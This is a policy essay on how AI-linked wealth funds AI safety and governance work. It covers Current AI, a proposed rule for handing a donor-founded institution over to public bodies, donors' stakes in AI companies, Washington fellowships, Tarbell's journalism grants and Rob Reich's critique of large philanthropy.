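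Current AI is the only one of the four that donors helped to found. Its founder, Martin Tisné, runs AI Collaborative, which Fortune (2025) describes as part of Omidyar Network's philanthropy. So Deb's employer did help create an international AI institution, though a very different one. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) announced $400 million at a Paris summit in February 2025 and named the French government, AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce and the Ford, MacArthur and McGovern foundations as core partners. Current AI works on shared data, open software and ways to hold AI systems to account.

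Current AI hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, the MacArthur Foundation said at the launch. Seventeen months later, The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* still put the total at just over $400 million, of which France had provided €100 million. More than a quarter of the five years had passed, and Current AI had raised about 16% of its target, nearly all of it on the first day.

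It has also been slow to spend. In June 2026 it made its first grants, totalling $3.2 million, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. That was less than 1% of the commitments. It has also worked with the Indian government's language unit to develop a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without the internet. In July it launched a chatbot that ten organisations had built in seven weeks. Ayah Bdeir, its chief executive, rejects judging it by size. But Harris and Deb's main argument for private money was speed, and this body had plenty of private money and still took 16 months to make its first grants.

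### The work nobody has taken on

Scientists now have two official ways to tell the world's governments what they know about AI. But Harris and Deb's priority was a staff that any legislature could call for help with a bill, and that still doesn't exist on the scale they wanted. Some charities and UN agencies advise governments on AI, but none keeps 50 experts ready to answer quickly.

| Harris and Deb's task | Progress by late 2026 |
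|---|---|
| Fast help for legislators and regulators | Scattered advice, no central service |
| A tested licensing standard | None publicly known |
| Watching for harms around the world | The UN panel reviews research; it doesn't run a monitoring service |
| Shared computing for researchers | National programmes, no global one |
| Bringing standards bodies together | Discussed at the UN dialogue, with no single coordinator |
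| AI for public benefit | Current AI has started |

Shared computing may get some public money. The UN wants $3 billion for a Global Fund on AI to build basic capacity in developing countries (Daily Tribune, 2026). That is at least thirty times the budget Harris and Deb describe as "tens of millions".

Suleyman and colleagues also wanted companies to share detailed information with their proposed panel. The UN panel mostly analyses existing research. It can assess what a company publishes about a model, but it has no special right to see the model itself.

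Donors can work on these gaps without founding an institution. Open Philanthropy gave $300,000 to a programme on cooperation between countries at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, the Canadian think tank that published Harris and Deb's paper. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues at the programme, outlines a treaty to speed up cooperation. A framework convention usually commits countries to general aims first and leaves the hard rules for later. It has the official standing that a donor's institution lacks, but it can't begin until governments sign it.

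### The case against a donor-made institution

Unelected donors would be funding an institution that helps write laws for people who had no say in choosing its staff. Harris and Deb could reply that elected legislators would still vote on every bill, but a small parliament short of lawyers might adopt the institution's draft almost unchanged. The institution could reduce that influence by publishing all its advice and offering more than one draft.

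American law offers a partial safeguard, since a charity's technical advice to a legislative committee generally doesn't count as lobbying if the committee requested it in writing. Drafting help on request would fit this exception fairly well, but Harris and Deb should probably drop advice on how to get a bill passed, which wouldn't qualify.

Most of the large donors are also American, and much of their money comes from technology companies. Governments elsewhere might suspect that the institution favoured those companies or US foreign policy. Current AI is some evidence that they would cooperate anyway. Six of its seven core partners are American, counting AI Collaborative, yet Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria are among the nine countries that signed up. But a government can more easily accept a free dataset than let a foreign donor's staff draft its laws. The institution could copy the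 UN panel's limit on members per nationality when it hires. A similar limit on funding would be much harder to meet, because few very rich people outside the United States fund this work.

Governments might ignore an institution created by donors. Official status doesn't guarantee their support either, since the United States voted against the UN panel's membership in February 2026. If the United States and China both ignored the institution's standards, they would have little effect on how companies build frontier models. The standards could still help the many countries that mainly buy AI systems and need rules for using them.

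A government could also resent a private body for doing work that the government considers its own. Small foreign ministries have few people who understand AI, and each new institution takes up more of their time. The existence of other bodies isn't a strong objection in itself. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts several overlapping institutions instead of a central one, and a group of experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University concluded that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

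Finally, temporary institutions tend to become permanent. After three years, this one would have 50 employees who wanted to keep their jobs and donors who were proud of it. The UN might not want to take on a new payroll of $15 million a year. The scientists' group that preceded the climate panel faded away once governments took over, but it had almost no staff or money to protect. Harris and Deb ask the institution to plan its own succession, which leaves the decision to the people who would lose most from a handover.

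### A handover rule

Donors could deal with much of this by setting the terms before hiring anyone. Suppose the institution costs $15 million a year and has nine directors, two of whom represent donors.

| Date | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before hiring | Ten governments from at least three UN regions ask for help in writing | If they don't, the donors keep their money |
| Month 12 | The institution opens talks on a transfer with the UN or another public body | The public body has two years to decide |
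| Month 24 | At least five governments commit a total of $5m a year | If they don't, the institution takes on no new projects |
| Month 24 | Both donor directors leave | Donors have no vote in the third year |
| Month 36 | The public body takes over | If it doesn't, the institution closes and publishes all its work |

The donor directors should leave in month 24 even if no government has paid. Otherwise a donor who wanted to stay in charge would benefit if governments refused to pay. Donors would still cover $10 million of the third year's costs, or all $15 million if governments gave nothing. Including $4 million set aside at the start to pay departing staff and finish work for governments, donors would spend $44 million to $49 million in total. After a transfer, they could still contribute up to a quarter of the budget, but would have no seat on the board.

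The talks need to start early because the UN is slow even when its members agree. Countries endorsed the idea of a scientific panel in September 2024 and appointed the panel's members 17 months later. An institution that waited until its third year to start talks would almost certainly run out of time.

Governments also have to believe the end date, because they would have no reason to contribute if they expected the donors to keep paying. The donors might well extend it, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative did when governments missed its deadline for the uranium reserve that Warren Buffett helped fund. That extension turned out well, so a sensible rule might allow one extra year, but only if the governments that had already paid asked for it. The founders could put the end date in the charter of a Swiss foundation so that the directors couldn't quietly remove it.

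The rule wouldn't give the donors a mandate for the first two years. Requiring ten written requests is the nearest substitute, and it would also be an inexpensive test of whether anyone wants the service. In late 2026, governments seem unlikely to ask for another general institution when they already have the UN panel, the dialogue and the network. They might ask for drafting help, and donors could try funding a team for that first. At Harris and Deb's implied rates, a team of 12 would cost roughly $7 million to $13 million over three years.

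## Do donors with AI fortunes have too much influence?

A team that drafted AI laws for governments would be hard to trust if its donors' wealth depended on AI companies' share prices. Critics say donors have a financial interest in the companies, use their money to steer politics and the press, and decide which of AI's dangers get studied. The financial ties are real, and donors have dealt with only some of them. There is good evidence that donors pay people who work on policy and news coverage, but little evidence that they tell those people what to say. The complaint that donors decide what gets studied is probably the strongest, because grantmakers have to choose which work to fund.

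### Donors' stakes in AI companies

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Anthropic's announcement also named Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic, according to Manifund) as investors. All four now supply or direct money for AI safety, so some of the people paying for outside scrutiny of Anthropic were among its first backers. Cari Tuna, Moskovitz's wife, told Forbes India that he invested "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money".

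The couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". That November, Forbes India estimated that the stake was worth about $500 million. Investors had valued Anthropic at $183 billion in its most recent completed funding round. If the estimate used that figure and the nonprofit has kept every share, the stake could have been worth about $4 billion when Anthropic listed, less some dilution from newer shares.

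Tuna and Moskovitz can't spend that gain on themselves, which removes the usual conflict of interest. But if Anthropic does well, they will have more money to give to causes they choose, including groups that test Anthropic.

Coefficient Giving announced a stricter rule for its own investments on 22 October 2026. It expects to invest in several for-profit AI and biosecurity companies over the coming years. By default, it and Good Ventures will give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys bed nets, so that they have no financial interest in companies affected by the policies they fund. Manifund reports that the likely total by the end of 2027, according to the charity's website, is in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

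The rule has a gap, because Coefficient is also a major donor to the malaria charity. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August that it was providing $212 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Suppose it planned to give the charity another $200 million next year and the donated shares turned out to be worth $50 million. It could cut its own grant to $150 million, leave the charity no worse off and spend the other $50 million on AI. Coefficient could prevent this by promising not to reduce its grants when the shares do well.

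The OpenAI Foundation has a much larger conflict of interest. It held about 26% of OpenAI after the company restructured in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also appoints the company's directors, and most of its own directors sit on the company's board. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the programme that includes grants for AI model safety. If a grantee found a serious flaw in OpenAI's models, the finding could reduce the value of nearly everything the Foundation owns.

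The OpenAI Foundation can't simply give its shares to a malaria charity, because it is supposed to hold OpenAI to its mission. But it could let outside scientists choose its safety grants, as the Health Effects Institute does with its research. Tax law might also force the Foundation to sell some of its shares. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the transcript of a July 2026 discussion, that he suspects the Foundation will eventually become a private foundation. US law generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to 20% of a company's voting shares.

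### What an 80% fall would do

Donors who hold shares in AI companies can sincerely want testers to find problems, but a damaging result could leave those donors with less to give. If such a result cut Anthropic's share price by 5%, the founders' pledged shares would lose about $5.6 billion. That is three times what the thirteen funders on Manifund's list expect to give this year. No tester is publicly known to have softened a result for this reason, and many of these donors say they give because they worry about the technology.

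A general fall in AI shares would be a bigger problem. The table shows the effect of an 80% fall, starting from Anthropic's listing price of $83.

| | Before | After an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic share price | $83 | $16.60 |
| Founders' pledges | $112bn | $22bn |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $71bn | $14bn |
| New charitable assets in Nan Ransohoff's forecast | $370bn | $74bn |
| Yearly giving at 10% of those assets | $37bn | $7.4bn |

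The last two rows assume that OpenAI's value falls as far as Anthropic's. TNW reports that Ransohoff's forecast could also rise to nearly $100 billion a year if valuations double and donors spend faster.

Falls this large do happen. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and Meta lost more than three-quarters of its value between September 2021 and November 2022. During Meta's fall, Open Philanthropy cut its planned 2022 giving to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million. The Future Fund, which depended on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, committed more than $130 million within months of opening in 2022, but his exchange collapsed that November and some recipients never got their grants.

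Even $7.4 billion a year would be four times what Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026, though most of it would go to other causes. The institutions most at risk would be those that hired staff while AI share prices were high. Suppose a testing body spends $15 million a year and gets 70% of it from donors whose wealth is in AI shares. If those donors cut their giving by 80%, the body loses $8.4 million, or 56% of its income. If they supply only 30% of its income, the same cut reduces it by 24%.

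Donors can reduce this risk by selling shares early and setting the cash aside for grants they have promised. Many Anthropic employees can't do this until spring 2027, as WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* explains. Finding donors from other technology companies may help less than it seems. Meta also spends heavily on AI, so any Meta shares Moskovitz still holds could fall at the same time.

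### A board seat and the Washington fellows

The clearest example of a safety donor gaining influence is Good Ventures' 2017 gift of $30 million to OpenAI. OpenAI was a nonprofit then, so the gift brought no shares, but Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined its board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership to matter more than the money. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. He now works there, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

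Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days. Nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy asked her to dismiss him. But Open Philanthropy's earlier grant had given its own leader a vote on how OpenAI was run, which critics with less money couldn't get.

The best-known account of donors' influence in Washington is an October 2023 Politico article, which reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some fellows worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, and others for congressional committees that deal with technology. Critics told Politico that this network was directing lawmakers' attention to future catastrophes and away from present problems such as biased algorithms. They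 also suspected that the licensing rules the network favoured would protect leading AI companies from smaller competitors.

Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was a separate organisation, and Horizon denied that it was promoting a donor's agenda. These replies don't fully answer the critics, because a fellow could promote a donor's agenda without instructions if the programme mostly attracts people who already share the donor's worries. An office with no AI expert will also probably trust one it gets for free. But Politico didn't identify a law that a fellow had changed at a donor's request.

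Companies pay for congressional staff too. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund another group of AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. If Congress excluded only foundation-funded fellows, it would have to rely more on those funded by AI companies. It would be fairer to publish who pays every fellow and which bills each one works on.

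Tuna and Moskovitz are open about wanting to affect policy. Forbes India describes them as trying to shape the AI companies' work through research, advocacy "and even lobbying". Their opponents also spend a lot. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Spending alone doesn't prove that either side changed a law.

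### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI has suspected some of its critics of working for a rival. In 2025 it was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, a co-founder who opposed its plan to restructure. As part of that case, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it to find out whether Musk was funding or directing them, NBC News reported that October.

OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small group that had supported a California AI safety bill and filed a court brief backing part of Musk's case. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, at his home. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI demanded information about the group's funding and everyone it had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Both groups said Musk had not funded them.

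OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode's decision to join the case raised fair questions about who was paying for it. Asking about funding is reasonable, since a court should know if one party is secretly funding another group's brief. But asking a watchdog for a list of its contacts goes well beyond its finances, and a small nonprofit may have to spend much of its budget on lawyers to answer. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that it didn't seem great.

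Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, but most of its money since then has come from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. OpenAI is not publicly known to have found evidence that Musk controlled any of these groups' criticism.

### Money for AI journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters who cover AI at other news organisations. In October 2026 it promised at least $10 million in grants to newsrooms, media ventures and reporting series by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes the centre as close to the AI safety movement.

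The first grant is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. NPR will get another $250,000 for reporting on AI, politics and money. Together, these grants exceed the roughly $400,000 that Tarbell had committed over the previous four years, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Most new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, compared with $1,000 to $20,000 before.

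Tarbell depends heavily on one funder. It has received $26.0 million since 2022, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, and $23.1 million of that (89%) came from Coefficient. Tallinn supplied another 8%. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna says Coefficient's AI safety programme includes "supporting high-quality journalism about the trajectory of AI development". Coefficient therefore funds AI coverage deliberately, but Tuna was describing support for journalism in general, not for particular stories.

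In 2025, OpenAI complained privately to NBC News that the author of a story was a Tarbell fellow and that the Future of Life Institute, which the story mentioned, was one of Tarbell's funders (Roush 2025, *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*). By October 2026, the institute's $150,000 made up only about 0.6% of everything Tarbell had received, so Tarbell's dependence on Coefficient is a far better reason for concern. NBC has disclosed the institute's support for Tarbell to readers, as the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* acknowledges.

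Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, says there is one firewall between donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose said Tarbell never interfered when it worked with Newton's publication, Platformer. In Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tarbell responds that attempts to discredit its reporters prove why their funding matters.

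A firewall can stop a donor from changing an article, but not from paying for more articles on a subject. Tarbell's priorities include coverage of how AI companies and their political allies influence American politics and regulation. That subject deserves coverage, and so does the influence of Tarbell's own donors. Tarbell could show its independence fairly convincingly by funding an investigation of Coefficient.

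Technology companies also pay for journalism. OpenAI and Microsoft funded a $10 million AI programme for local news at the Lenfest Institute, starting with five news organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). A newsroom that wants help with AI may therefore have to choose between money from the industry and money from people worried about AI.

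| Case | Documented | Alleged, without public proof |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board | Open Philanthropy's leader got a seat alongside a $30m grant | The donor directed the later dismissal of Altman |
| Washington fellows | Open Philanthropy helped pay for them | They changed laws on a donor's behalf |
| Subpoenaed nonprofits | Some opposed OpenAI's restructuring, as Musk did | Musk directed their criticism |
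| Tarbell | Coefficient supplied 89% of its money | Donors changed what reporters wrote |

### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Funding does favour catastrophic risk. Manifund's funders gave $566 million in 2025, more than five times the yearly average of Humanity AI, the foundations' initiative on democracy, work and security. A researcher who studies whether advanced AI could deceive its developers can therefore apply to far richer donors than one who studies biased hiring software.

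Critics think this distracts the public as well. After the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI researchers replied that talk of powerful future minds left out what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such talk distracts people, using more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI destroying humanity made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

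That is fairly good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show how funding affects researchers, who can't use a grant for one subject to work on another. It is also unclear whether money for catastrophic risk would otherwise have gone to present harms. About half of the $2 billion Coefficient is expected to give in 2026 is for charities that GiveWell recommends, mostly in global health. If Coefficient gave less to AI safety, the money might well go to bed nets rather than to research on hiring software.

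AI fortunes do pay for work on some present or near-term problems. Altman contributed $14 million to a $60 million study of unconditional cash payments, according to Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). Over three years, about a third of the 3,000 participants received $1,000 a month and the rest $50. Those who got the larger sum spent much of it on essentials and had more freedom to choose their work and housing, but the cash didn't solve problems such as chronic illness.

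This is a useful experiment, but it also illustrates what O'Connor calls the "system critique" of philanthropy. On this view, foundations treat the problems their wealth creates without challenging how they got the wealth. A study of cash payments addresses how to help people if AI takes their jobs, but not whether companies should develop AI that quickly. The critique applies less well to Tallinn, who wants speed limits and off-switches for AI, which could cost some AI investors a great deal of money if governments adopted them.

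### One intellectual community

Coefficient has long supported effective altruism, a movement that several of its founders and early staff sympathized with. Berger told Smith that the label "has a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from elsewhere, but he said that Coefficient funds much of the movement's infrastructure. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined. They are a tiny part of Anthropic's workforce, so their interest may be a poor guide to how most employees will give.

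New funders don't always bring new opinions. Lightcone Commons gave applicants another place to apply, but Tallinn and Moskovitz are among its main donors, as they are at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lightcone Commons' fifteen evaluators include Lowe Lundin, who also runs the Transformative AI Fund, and the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, who are well known in the same circles. An applicant whom this community distrusts might get several rejections for much the same reason.

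People in the community mostly agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, though they disagree about other important things. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are evaluators at Lightcone Commons, want governments to stop companies from building superintelligent AI, while Coefficient funds researchers who try to make the companies' systems safer. A panel that included a labour economist, a civil rights lawyer and someone who thought the danger was exaggerated would be more likely to catch mistakes the community shares.

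Grantees rarely criticise their funders in public, unsurprisingly, since many expect to ask for more money. Asterisk, which hosted the July discussion, receives money from Coefficient and says it keeps full editorial control. Transformer, which Tarbell publishes, says Coefficient is its main funder. These disclosures help readers, but some of the most detailed reporting and debate about Coefficient's influence still depends on its money.

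### Rob Reich's case against large philanthropy

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues that large philanthropy is a form of power because it uses private money to influence public life. People with power in a democracy usually have to answer to someone. Voters can remove a politician, and customers can leave a company, but neither can do much about a foundation whose grants they dislike. Reich therefore thinks big philanthropy "deserves scrutiny, not gratitude" (quoted in O'Connor).

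Taxpayers also help pay for these donations. Suppose a founder in the top US tax bracket has shares worth $1 million that originally cost almost nothing. Selling them would leave the founder with about $762,000 after federal tax. If the founder donates them instead, the deduction can save up to about $350,000 in tax on other income. The gift could therefore cost the founder as little as about $412,000, with lost tax revenue covering the other $588,000. Reich accepts that people may give away their money as they like, but he sees no reason for the public to subsidise their giving without getting something in return.

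O'Connor notes that the right makes similar complaints. US Vice-President JD Vance and Hungary's Viktor Orbán have attacked large foundations as unaccountable. Orbán's government also restricted groups that received money from the financier George Soros, which shows that a government can use this argument to punish its critics.

Reich doesn't want to abolish foundations. In his 2018 book *Just Giving*, he argues that their lack of accountability is useful because it lets them pay for experiments that might take 20 years or fail completely. Politicians need results before the next election, and companies need profits. If an experiment works, Reich thinks donors should present the evidence to the public and ask a legislature to adopt the approach. He calls this an "audition" for legitimacy.

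### Reich and Berger in July 2026

Berger answered Reich from a different starting point, having come to philanthropy by asking what he personally owed to other people. He sees a billionaire's giving as broadly the same activity as a small donation, and he thinks Reich leaves too little room for individuals to act on their own idea of a good world. He also said that experiments aren't the only justification for philanthropy, because markets and elections neglect many people. For example, children who would benefit from a malaria vaccine can't vote in US elections or pay enough to interest drug companies.

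Reich replied that wanting to express one's values doesn't entitle anyone to tax breaks and a permanent institution. He described how Bill Gates saw a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and decided to try the curriculum in the United States. Reich said he also gets ideas about education when he exercises, but doesn't have the money to test them on public schools. He conceded more about malaria, saying that his theory concerns citizens of a democracy and doesn't transfer easily to the rest of the world, where philanthropy may be a worthwhile second best until governments can do the job.

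AI safety falls between these cases. An AI disaster could harm Americans, who can vote, so Berger's argument about malaria applies only partly. It applies better to people in countries without frontier AI companies, who face some of the same risks but have little say over those companies. Reich's idea of an audition fits independent testing well. Donors pay to develop the tests, and a government can later adopt them or hire the staff. Berger told Smith that governments were likely to hire people Coefficient funds.

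A legislature's assessment of a donor-funded project is less fair if the donor also pays to persuade legislators. A foundation that funds a testing method, fellows in congressional offices and reporting on AI policy might influence a legislature's opinion of the method through all three grants, even though each could be defensible by itself. Reich said that philanthropists run a greater risk of becoming a "plutocratic force" the more they try to change public policy.

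Even so, Reich recommended Coefficient to new donors. He said wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of these. Giving through an organisation such as Coefficient lets them do all three. Reich knows Coefficient well because he sat on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell. But if many donors took his advice, the same few grantmakers would control more of the money. Berger expects well under half of the new money to be given on the advice of established organisations like his.

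### Four remedies

More donors would help most if they had different sources of wealth and different advisers. According to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*, outside donors gave more than $300 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendations in the two years before it changed its name, mostly to global health. They therefore did little to spread the cost of AI safety. Donations from Anthropic's employees could make the field less dependent on one couple while tying more of its funding to Anthropic's share price.

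Disclosure is easier, and donors can start immediately. US private foundations have to publish their grants, but public charities generally don't have to name their donors. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report major donors to the state, partly because it might discourage people from supporting unpopular causes. Voluntarily naming donors above a threshold, such as Tarbell's $10,000, protects small donors' privacy while identifying the large ones. The donor list of an organization that tests AI systems would be more useful if it also showed which large donors hold shares in the companies it examines.

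Spending down means giving away a fortune within a set period instead of preserving it forever. Reich and Berger both encourage new donors to give quickly. Reich called donor-advised funds a "scandal" because money can sit in them for years after the donor gets the tax benefit. Berger thought they mattered less and said they pay out about 20% a year on average. Many accounts could still be idle, because the average would be 20% even if two of ten equal funds paid out everything and the other eight paid nothing.

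Spending down is also slow when a fortune keeps growing. Moskovitz and Tuna had about $21 billion in late 2025, counting his personal wealth and their foundation's assets. If that money earned 7% a year and they gave away $2 billion a year, it would last about 20 years. At 10%, it would never run out. Giving faster would end their influence sooner but increase it in the meantime, so it is a better answer to Reich's worry about permanent foundations than to the complaint that a few donors already dominate AI safety.

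Public money has the strongest claim to legitimacy because voters can remove the people who spend it. It also need not fall when AI share prices do, although governments can cut budgets for other reasons. One option is a compulsory fee on frontier AI companies, with a public agency choosing the testers, so that companies could no longer dismiss a tester by refusing to pay. The US Food and Drug Administration already gets nearly half of its budget from industry fees. A legislature would have to pass a law to impose the fee on AI companies. Until one does, testers that turn down donors' money will mostly have to take money from the companies.
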